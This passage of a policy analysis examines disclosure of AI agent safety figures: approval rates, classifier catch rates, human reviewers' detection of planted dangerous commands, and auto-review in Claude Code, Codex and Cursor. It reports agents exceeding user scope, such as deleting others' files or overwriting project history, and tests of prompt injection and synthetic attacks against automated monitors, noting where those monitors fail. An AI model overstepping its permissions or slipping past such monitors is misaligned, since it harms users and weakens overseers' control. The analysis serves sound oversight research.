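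Disclosure might also change how customers use a product. A business that learns that an agent's automated reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions may keep buying the agent but stop giving it access to a live database. This could prevent a loss much larger than the cost of measuring the miss rate. It could also protect people who never chose the agent, such as the business's own customers, whose interests these simple models leave out.

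A mandate is most likely to be wasteful if the required figure is expensive to produce and nobody would act on it, or if customers already draw the right conclusion from a firm's silence. Approval rates are cheap to produce but support few decisions on their own. A customer deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised could use miss rates, although these cost more to produce.

Compulsion can also drive out small firms. In the example, a firm with a product worth less than $10 would lose money by publishing and might close, even though some buyers valued the product. Much of the cost of measuring a miss rate is the same for a startup as for Google, so a16z's concern about small companies has some basis. Limiting the duty to large providers would address this concern but leave customers of small providers uninformed.

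These models all assume that buyers can trust what a firm publishes. Dranove and Jin count a seller's own statements as quality disclosure only if someone can independently verify them. By this standard, the unchecked crisis-referral counts due in Washington and California would be a weak form of disclosure. Dranove and Jin also stress that disclosure measures sellers in a standard way, so buyers can compare them. Even a company that wants to be open can't easily make itself comparable with others on its own.

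### From a published number to a changed product

A published figure will change a product only if someone's response to it matters to the provider, as when customers might switch to a safer rival. Dranove and Jin cite the conventional view that strong reviews in the magazine Consumer Reports were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in the United States in the 1970s. Published figures can help customers because their own experience with a product is often a poor guide to its quality. Drivers may not know whether a defect caused their brakes to wear out early, and a programmer who loses files may not know whether to blame the AI agent or a badly worded instruction.

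Customers will switch only if they see the figures before choosing, understand them and find a better alternative that is not too expensive to move to. They must also value safety over convenience. Some programmers find permission requests annoying and would choose an agent that asks less often, especially if someone else will suffer from its mistakes.

Large business customers can write a figure into a contract, for example by reserving the right to cancel if the miss rate exceeds 10%. Grossman's paper also examines warranties, which are useful when buyers can't verify quality but can easily see a breakdown. If a seller offers less than a full warranty, rational buyers conclude that the seller is trying to mislead them. An AI provider could similarly promise to pay for any data that its agent deletes without permission.

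However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. The chance that an agent deletes data also depends on what the customer lets it access and whether anyone is watching it, so a good provider might still refuse to cover customers who use auto-approve. A workable contract would have to define the covered event and the permitted settings, and give both sides access to the agent's logs. Only big customers are likely to have the bargaining power to get one.

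Investors respond to a disclosed figure if it changes their expectations of a company's profits. Insurers need to know how it affects claims, which they can't calculate from a miss rate alone. The expected loss is roughly the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts, times the miss rate, times the average damage per miss. With 1,000 attempts a year, a 5% miss rate and average damage of $2,000, the expected loss would be $100,000, and halving the miss rate would justify a premium up to $50,000 lower.

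Regulators can use published figures to set standards. A US law from 2000 required disclosure of cars' rollover risks, and Dranove and Jin credit this with fostering the minimum performance standards for rollovers that a 2005 law specified. An agency would need the legal power to set such a standard for AI, and enough technical knowledge to choose a sensible level. Plaintiffs generally have to show that they were injured and that the provider is responsible, and a published miss rate might help them show that the provider knew about a danger.

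Some critics object that disclosure laws invite lawsuits. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that H.R. 8094 seemed to be more about creating "further avenues for litigation" than about transparency. The threat of lawsuits over published figures makes publishing riskier, so it should lead companies to publish less when they have a choice.

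Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a firm that risks a lawsuit if it withholds bad news. They find that this risk crowds out disclosures of good news, but that stricter laws may still be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is proprietary. For such a lawsuit to succeed, a court would have to be able to establish that the firm had the bad news and should have disclosed it.

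Engineers and managers may also respond to their rivals' figures, even if no customer ever reads them. Chris MacKenzie of ARI, which supports H.R. 8094, told Bloomberg Government that transparency encourages companies to "race to the top" on safety. A company that measures its own miss rate still doesn't know how it compares with its rivals'. A safety team could make a stronger case for more staff if it learned that a competitor missed 5% of the actions in a test while its own product missed 17%. This would work only if the companies used the same test and managers cared about doing badly, perhaps because it affected their bonuses or made it harder to recruit.

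Internal comparison requires less from outsiders than the other routes, and consumer switching probably requires the most. Studies of disclosure in other industries have measured how buyers and sellers respond.

### The multitask problem and Goodhart's law

Any of these responses gives a provider a reason to improve the published figure, but improving the figure does not always make the product safer. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a general version of this problem in 1991. When workers have several tasks and their employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. The employer may then do better by offering weak incentives for every task.

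For example, suppose a provider has ten safety engineers. Five improve the classifier that reviews the agent's commands, and five build a tool for recovering deleted files. If the provider has to publish only the classifier's catch rate, it can improve its public record by moving all ten engineers to the classifier. The classifier gets better, but customers may permanently lose more files.

Edmans and colleagues apply similar reasoning to financial disclosure. A firm can credibly publish its earnings but not the quality of its corporate culture, so a manager who has to disclose more about earnings may neglect the culture to raise earnings. They cite a survey in which 78% of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets. In their model, managers invest efficiently if investors can see both kinds of information or neither, and a legal cap on disclosure can make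 a firm more valuable.

This is a good argument against publishing only one convenient safety metric, but it is weaker as an argument for publishing none. In the model, a manager who discloses nothing makes the investments that are best for the firm's value. An AI company that made those investments could still spend too little on safety, and have neither a good classifier nor a good recovery tool, because much of the harm may fall on people other than its owners.

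Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The higher catch rate in the example with the ten engineers at least reflected a better classifier, but a figure used as a target can improve when nothing else has.

The approval rate is especially vulnerable to manipulation. Customers may see a high rate as a sign that an agent proposes sensible actions, which gives the provider a reason to raise it. The provider can do this by making the agent better at understanding what users want, or by making it ask about trivial things. In the earlier example, saved rules allowed 60 actions without a prompt. If the agent had asked about those as well and the user had accepted them all, the approval rate would have risen from 95% to 98%, but the user would have faced two and a half times as many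 requests and probably paid less attention to each.

If customers instead see a high approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, the provider will want a lower one. Removing approval requests for harmless actions would lower the rate and help users. But the provider could also lower it by removing every kind of request that users nearly always accept, and some of those requests may concern actions that are usually fine but occasionally disastrous.

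Requiring providers to publish a catch rate would reward them for better classifiers and clearer warnings to human reviewers. It would also reward them for blocking too much, unless they had to publish the false-positive rate too. A provider could also raise its catch rate by choosing an easier test. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real cases but only 5.7% of synthetic ones, so its catch rate would be about 89% on a test with equal numbers of each and about 93% if nine-tenths of the cases were synthetic. An outside body could prevent this by choosing the test cases and keeping them secret until the test.

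The catch rate can also fall when a product becomes safer. Suppose an agent attempts 80 obviously dangerous actions and 20 subtle ones, and its reviewer catches 95% of the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones. The reviewer catches 88% overall and misses 12 actions. If the provider then trains the agent to stop attempting the obvious actions, the reviewer misses only 8, but its catch rate falls to 60%. A provider worried about its published catch rate might put off this improvement. If it instead published the number of dangerous actions that got through, along with the total number of sessions, its results would improve whether it made the agent safer or the reviewer better.

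Incident counts are closer to what customers care about. Publishing them rewards providers for anything that prevents harm, including backups, limits on what an agent can access and training that makes the agent more cautious. But a provider can also lower its count without preventing harm, by looking less hard for incidents, defining them narrowly or attributing them to user error. Letting customers report incidents directly to whoever publishes the count would provide some protection against this.

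Counts of serious incidents also vary by chance. A small provider that averages two a year will have none in about one year out of seven and five or more in about one out of 19, even if its product never changes. Customers could easily mistake this variation for improvement or decline.

The online marketplace eBay faced a similar choice between measuring outcomes and measuring what sellers do. *Designing Quality Certificates*, by Hui, Jin and Liu, studies eBay's 2016 redesign of its Top Rated Seller program, which removed most consumer reports from the criteria and added direct measures of sellers' inputs. Outcomes are more relevant to buyers, but they also depend partly on chance, which may discourage sellers from making an effort. For AI agents, inputs could include the share of activity that a provider monitors, or whether the agent makes a backup before deleting anything. A small provider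 could control these inputs completely, but it could also meet a backup requirement with copies that nobody has tried to restore.

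## Experiments on whether human approval catches dangerous actions

An approval rate alone can't show whether people catch dangerous actions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 permission requests, 10 of them for dangerous actions. One reviewer rejects those 10 and 290 harmless ones. Another rejects 300 harmless ones and none of the 10. Both approve 97% of requests, the same rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code users, but the first reviewer's catch rate is 100% and the second's is 0%.

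Dangerous requests are so rare in this example that they barely affect the approval rate. If a reviewer went from catching none of them to catching all of them, and treated harmless requests as before, the rate would fall only from 97% to 96.9%. Researchers can measure the share of dangerous requests a reviewer catches by planting requests they know are dangerous.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

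Anthropic published a study of this kind in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only the text changed, so approving the request never ran anything dangerous.

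The testers rejected the planted command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught the command. The other cells in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
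| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table suggests that people would add little as a backup to the classifier. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. Some commands may have been harder for both to recognize as dangerous.

Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

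With this many testers, chance alone would rarely move the overall catch rate outside about 12% to 16%. The study's design is a bigger concern. A tester who approves a destructive command in a test environment loses nothing, while a programmer working on their own code could lose a week's work. The testers also knew less about the project than its owner would, so they were less able to judge whether a command belonged there. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, but programmers working on their own code would probably still do better than 13.6%, though the study can't show by how much.

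Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify changing it. Its article describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous but does not list them, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or how many kinds of danger they covered. Real agents often cause harm through commands that seem to fit the task, such as deleting old files that turn out to belong to a colleague. Those might be harder for both people and the classifier to catch than a blatantly dangerous command unrelated to the task. The article also gives no false-positive rate for the testers, so readers can't tell whether the few who rejected the planted command read carefully or rejected many requests.

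Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, rating how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

Anthropic's percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Without the flagging rates, nobody can tell which mode was safer overall. Users also choose their own mode, so the two groups may do different work.

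### The classifier on other tests

The classifier is a separate language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision about each command it receives and reasons at length only about those it flags.

Anthropic tested both steps on the 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and on a sample of employees' ordinary work. The quick step alone missed 6.6% of the real cases and blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in the sample. Adding the slower step reduced the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic shipped the two-step version, accepting more misses in order to interrupt users less often.

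Another reason to distrust approval rates is that a reviewer who approves more requests can be much better at catching the dangerous ones. If the classifier reviewed the 10,000 requests in the first example, it would block about eight dangerous requests and 40 harmless ones, for an approval rate of 99.5%. People who approved 97% and performed like the testers would catch one or two dangerous requests.

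In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who manually approves every action with care. This is compatible with the later study, in which most testers clearly did not review with care. Anthropic chose some of the 52 cases because an employee had rejected the action, so they can't be used to measure how well careful people do.

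Anthropic also commissioned tests from two outside organizations. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Apollo had kept secret. The classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and secret attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure is probably somewhat too low, since Anthropic had studied some of the attacks.

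Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios 10 times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the coding agent Codex with OpenAI's automated reviewer.

The result is much better evidence about Claude models than about the classifier. When Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's latest models without any permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Neither commissioned test included human reviewers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval but wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

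An independent test gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. The tasks came from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier stress test in which auto mode also let through most actions that exceeded the user's request. In the newer test, Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 such actions (54%). Codex's automated reviewer missed 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%).

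The main reason was that the requests were vague. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not say whose, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-positive rate fell from 42% to 2%.

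A human reviewer who owned the files would have known which ones to keep without having to write it down. This is probably the strongest argument for asking the user, and Anthropic's study could not test it because the testers did not own the code.

The classifier's miss rate was 11% on planted commands, 17% on real cases of overstepping, 7% on Apollo's attacks after strengthening and 54% on vague requests. Anthropic updated the classifier between some of these tests, but the choice of test cases probably explains much of the difference. Results also varied when Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's classifier the same 24 actions on three occasions. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

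### Fatigue and other reasons people miss things

People did much better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those actions.

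Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw plain-language descriptions instead of commands, and answered only 18 requests. More than a third of the actions, seven in all, were out of scope, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Some of these seven were also fairly harmless. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

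For a second group, a model screened the 18 actions first and referred 10 to the participant. It referred all seven that were out of scope, but participants approved 46% of those. The combination therefore blocked 54%, slightly less than when people reviewed all 18 actions.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the out-of-scope requests they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The third group saw fewer requests, about 11 on average instead of 18, so its members should have been more careful if fatigue were the main problem. The comparison is imperfect because the requests they saw depended on the rules they had chosen, but it suggests that reducing the number of requests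 does not guarantee that people will read the rest.

Fatigue could still matter in longer sessions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, and finds that asking about more actions can eventually make a system less safe. To illustrate this with the rates from Anthropic's study, suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, including 10 dangerous ones spread evenly, and the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the agent asks about every action, the reviewer catches 0.6 of the 10 on average. If a filter passes on only the 50 actions it rates riskiest, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches about 1.4, which still leaves more than eight uncaught.

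Turan's model is not evidence about how real people tire, but the same paper reports that human reviewers agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky. A catch rate is therefore easiest to interpret for blatantly dangerous actions, where nearly everyone agrees on the right answer.

Evidence from real code reviews also points to fatigue, but not conclusively. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 of the agents' proposed changes. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. People wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so these reviewers did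 not just become more lenient about all code.

The researchers acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more of it. An overlapping team, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), reanalyzed the same data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. They confirm that approval rose but describe the change as small and gradual, and they find no decline in how varied or specific the comments were. Neither analysis measured code quality, so neither shows which explanation is right.

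Some permission requests don't give people enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to auto-approve. In 31, the request did not tell the user enough, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. This might help explain why Anthropic's testers missed so many dangerous actions even early in a session, since a command that looks clearly dangerous to a security researcher may not look dangerous to other people.

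Asking users how confident they are would not reveal what they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden bug. The code passed the automatic checks, and participants knew that the checks covered only the basics. They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden bugs. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

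A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden bugs in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it could easily be far off. Feedback may have helped more. Participants caught 28% of the hidden bugs in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions turned out, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

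### How developers supervise agents

Developers also supervise agents in ways that don't show up in permission requests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put most of their effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan and checking the finished code.

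The developers also took shortcuts when checking the agent's work. Many assumed that the agent had followed the plan, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. One developer read and approved every line, while another checked only the plan and the result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. Developers might supervise differently now that agents can work for hours.

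According to Anthropic's data, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. This is consistent with developers doing much of their checking when they agree on a plan, in which case they may supervise more than a high approval rate for individual commands suggests. But an agent can still run a destructive command while carrying out a good plan.

Checking the finished code may not reveal such a command either, because deleting a database or reading a password file might leave no trace there. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that people who review code carefully are not much more careful about actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers.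 This difference could easily be due to chance.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners' permission decisions. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests, and the gap remained. These results rely on volunteers describing their own habits. The study suggests that people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, even if they don't trust the agent more.

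### Planted tests in a public report

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of human oversight should measure whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether they can recover, "not merely the presence of an approval widget". The share of planted problems that people catch would measure detection.

Suppose two companies each report an approval rate of 97%, but one also reports that its users catch 14% of planted commands and the other reports 60%. Customers could not have seen this difference from the approval rates alone. A business that uses the first product would know not to count on its staff to stop a dangerous command.

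A company could plant commands as Anthropic did, by changing only the text of a request, but do it with consenting users working on their own projects. That would fix the largest weakness of the 1,053-tester study. Reliably distinguishing a 14% catch rate from a 20% one would require about 600 planted requests per product, which isn't many for a widely used agent. Separate figures for different kinds of danger, or for early and late in a session, would require several times as many.

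Planted requests would also give users more requests to answer, and some users would resent being tricked. But if the company told them afterwards what they had missed, the tests might improve their attention as well as measure it. Dissanayake and colleagues' second round gives some reason to expect this.

The report would still need the false-positive rate and an estimate of how often agents attempt dangerous actions in real use, which a planted test can't measure. If an automated reviewer screens actions first, the company should also report how many planted actions get past both the reviewer and the user. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged every out-of-scope action, so a report on the model alone would have shown a perfect detection rate, but people then approved nearly half of those actions.

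## Usage data AI firms have published and the product changes around them

Between February and August 2026, Anthropic published three sets of figures on how people supervise Claude Code, and it announced auto mode as the default when it published the third. OpenAI published figures on distressed ChatGPT users in October 2025, after updating the model that responds to them. Both companies had decided on the main product change before outsiders saw the numbers, so the two cases are better evidence that companies use internal data to change products than that publishing the data leads to changes.

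### Auto-approval and interruptions in February 2026

When Anthropic released its February study, Claude Code's default setting required users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

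The users who reached 750 sessions were unusually heavy users of Claude Code. The analysis covered only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day. Part of the increase may reflect the kind of person who uses Claude Code that much, and an ordinary user might change less with experience.

Most interruptions probably have little to do with safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already received enough help (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). Some of the corrections may have stopped a dangerous action, but Anthropic did not report such cases separately.

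The comparison also depends on whether interventions are counted per turn or per minute. Beginners intervene in 5% of turns and experienced users in 9%, but if experienced users' turns last twice as long, they intervene slightly less often per minute of the agent's work. Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

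Anthropic could measure all this because Claude Code is its own product. It knows much less about agents that other companies build on its models. For those, it had Claude examine nearly a million individual actions and estimate whether a person was involved. The estimate was 73%, which is probably too high because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, as irreversible. Anthropic cannot reliably link these actions into sessions or see whether a customer has someone checking the results later. A law that required only model developers to publish approval rates would therefore miss most agents that other companies build.

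Anthropic also advised policymakers that it was too early to require particular forms of oversight, such as having a person approve every action. It expected such rules to slow people down without necessarily improving safety. This position suited Anthropic, which was about to sell an alternative to manual approval, although the experiments on human reviewers give the advice some support. The advice is compatible with disclosure, since a company can report how often users step in without requiring them to do so. The researchers also wrote that their data existed "because we chose to build the infrastructure to collect it", so a company that had not built it would have had no such data to publish.

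### From 93% approval to 97%

Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% when it introduced auto mode and 97% in August. If both figures measure the same thing, the share of requests that users rejected fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%.

Any rise in the acceptance rate could reflect better proposals from Claude, less attention from users, or a change in who was answering prompts as some people moved to auto mode. More and more users were also writing rules that let routine commands run without a prompt, which should have lowered the rate by removing requests they would nearly always have accepted. Anthropic did not say which period or how many requests either figure covered, so outsiders can't choose between these explanations or even be sure that the rate rose.

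Other figures in the August announcement are more informative because they show how often nobody reviews an agent's commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. In June, 49.5% of active users had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without approval.

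Many of these rules were extremely broad. According to Anthropic, "5% allow any shell command outright", and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The share of active users who had let the agent run almost anything is about 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second. A disclosure law would have to define each denominator to prevent this ambiguity.

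Anthropic published only one figure for the share of users with such rules. It also reported that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week, so it was evidently tracking it over time.

Anthropic took the much higher rejection rate for plans, 39%, as a sign that people think harder about them, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as when a programmer prefers a different design.

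### The new default

On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would run in auto mode by default from August 14. Users who had chosen another default might see a prompt asking whether to switch. Enterprise customers still had to turn auto mode on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic also stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computing the classifier uses.

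Anthropic had reasons besides safety for the change. It wrote that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its newest models running for hours, and that business users who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes. Those users had chosen auto mode, so they may have been more productive even without it.

The safety case rested partly on the study of 1,053 testers and partly on the comparison of flagged sessions from real use. Among those flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. A model scored each session's severity from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a harmless, reversible change to local files and 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. The percentages count sessions that scored 7 or more, but Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested, which makes the result less likely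 to depend on the choice of 7 as the cutoff.

Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions. If there were 200 of each kind, the percentages would work out to about 13 harmful sessions against 5, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance. With 2,000 of each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The sessions also came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. Companies with sensitive code are probably less likely to agree, and they may have the most to lose from a destructive command. When the sessions took place, users still had to choose auto mode. Users who are in it only because it became the default may watch the agent less closely than those who chose it, or work on different things.

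A harder problem is that the grading model also had to judge what the user had asked for. If it sometimes mistook a vague request for permission, as the classifier did, it would count some of the harm that auto mode let through as requested by the user and leave it out of the 2.4%. People could estimate the size of this error by grading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each came from.

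Anthropic could have settled most of these questions by randomly delaying the new default for some accounts and comparing serious harm per session between those accounts and the rest. The August announcement reports no such trial. It describes three harmful actions that auto mode prevented inside the company, including an attempt to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, but doesn't describe any that auto mode missed.

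Anthropic announced the August figures and the change on the same day, after several months of testing, so outside reaction to those figures cannot have caused the change. The earlier figures might have contributed, but Anthropic cited its own observations that users were bypassing checks or approving nearly everything. Planning to publish may still have affected how carefully it tested. A company that expects to defend a new default in public has more reason to commission outside tests, as Anthropic did, than one that can change it quietly.

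On October 22, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. It noted that the data in its article covered only Claude Code, but it gave no equivalent figures for the other apps. Programmers can often restore earlier versions of their files, but someone whose agent sends an email to the wrong person can't take it back. The coding data can't show whether the classifier would do better or worse on such actions.

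Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if users who know what is at stake catch far more than the 13.6% the testers caught. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for such users.

### Figures for Codex and Cursor

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April 2026. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox that limits the files it can change and blocks internet access, and it must ask the user before doing anything outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that can answer these requests instead.

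Ten thousand actions by Codex agents working for OpenAI's own staff illustrate the effect of automated review. Codex took 9,280 of these actions inside the sandbox and needed permission for the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so it stopped to ask a person three times, compared with the 720 times it would have asked under manual approval.

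The makers of Cursor, a rival coding tool, also replaced most human approval with a classifier. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. The mode is now the default for new users.

| Product | Published figure | Who decides | Denominator | Whose use |
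|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97% approved | User | Permission requests | Customers |
| Codex | 99.1% approved | Automated reviewer | Requests to act outside the sandbox | OpenAI staff |
| Codex | 99.93% approved | Sandbox rules and automated reviewer | All actions | OpenAI staff |
| Cursor | About 4% blocked | Automated reviewer | Reviewed actions | Customers |
| Cursor | About 7% interrupted | Automated reviewer and agent | Chats in Auto-review mode | Customers |

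These figures can't be used to rank the three products. Codex's 99.93% is higher than Claude Code's 97% mainly because it includes thousands of actions that never needed permission. OpenAI's 99.1% seems to come from requests that its employees had already approved. If so, it measures how often the reviewer agrees with those employees, some of whom may have approved requests without reading them. Neither company's article gives an approval rate for its customers, so readers can't check whether those customers approve as readily as Claude Code's users.

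Trębacz and colleagues reported that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent had overstepped. It did far worse on the vague requests in Yang and colleagues' independent test.

For prompt injection, OpenAI's main figure is a 99.3% catch rate for attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. OpenAI reports in a footnote that the rate falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. This raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%, about fourteen times as high. OpenAI says that the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because they were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. That may be reasonable, but a customer who mainly worries about deleted files would want the 90.2% figure.

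Gomes and McPeak describe a careful testing process that used 6,122 labeled examples from internal work, plus synthetic examples of rare dangers. They also reran cases to find those where the classifier gave inconsistent results. Cursor tells its customers how rarely the classifier interferes with their work, but not its miss rate, which is how often it fails to protect them.

All three companies said they replaced manual approval partly because users were tired or inattentive. OpenAI and Anthropic both found users working around approval with a rule that lets the agent run any Python command. OpenAI wrote that a "sizable minority" of its internal users had such a rule, but didn't give a number. The companies may have influenced one another, but each was also reacting to its own users' behavior.

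### OpenAI's mental health figures

OpenAI published its figures on distressed users on October 27, 2025. It had already acknowledged that some content got past ChatGPT's safeguards because a classifier underestimated how serious it was, but had not said how often this happened. Two weeks before the figures came out, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults.

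OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted each 0.15% figure into about 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. Because the three groups overlap, adding them up would overstate the total. It could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the two larger groups are the same people and include everyone in the smallest, to about 3 million, if almost nobody is in more than one group.

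These figures describe users and do not show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened their problems. How ChatGPT responded is more relevant to judging the product, and OpenAI measured this in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired responses from GPT-4o | Automated tests: compliant responses, previous and updated GPT-5 | Real traffic: estimated fall in noncompliant responses |
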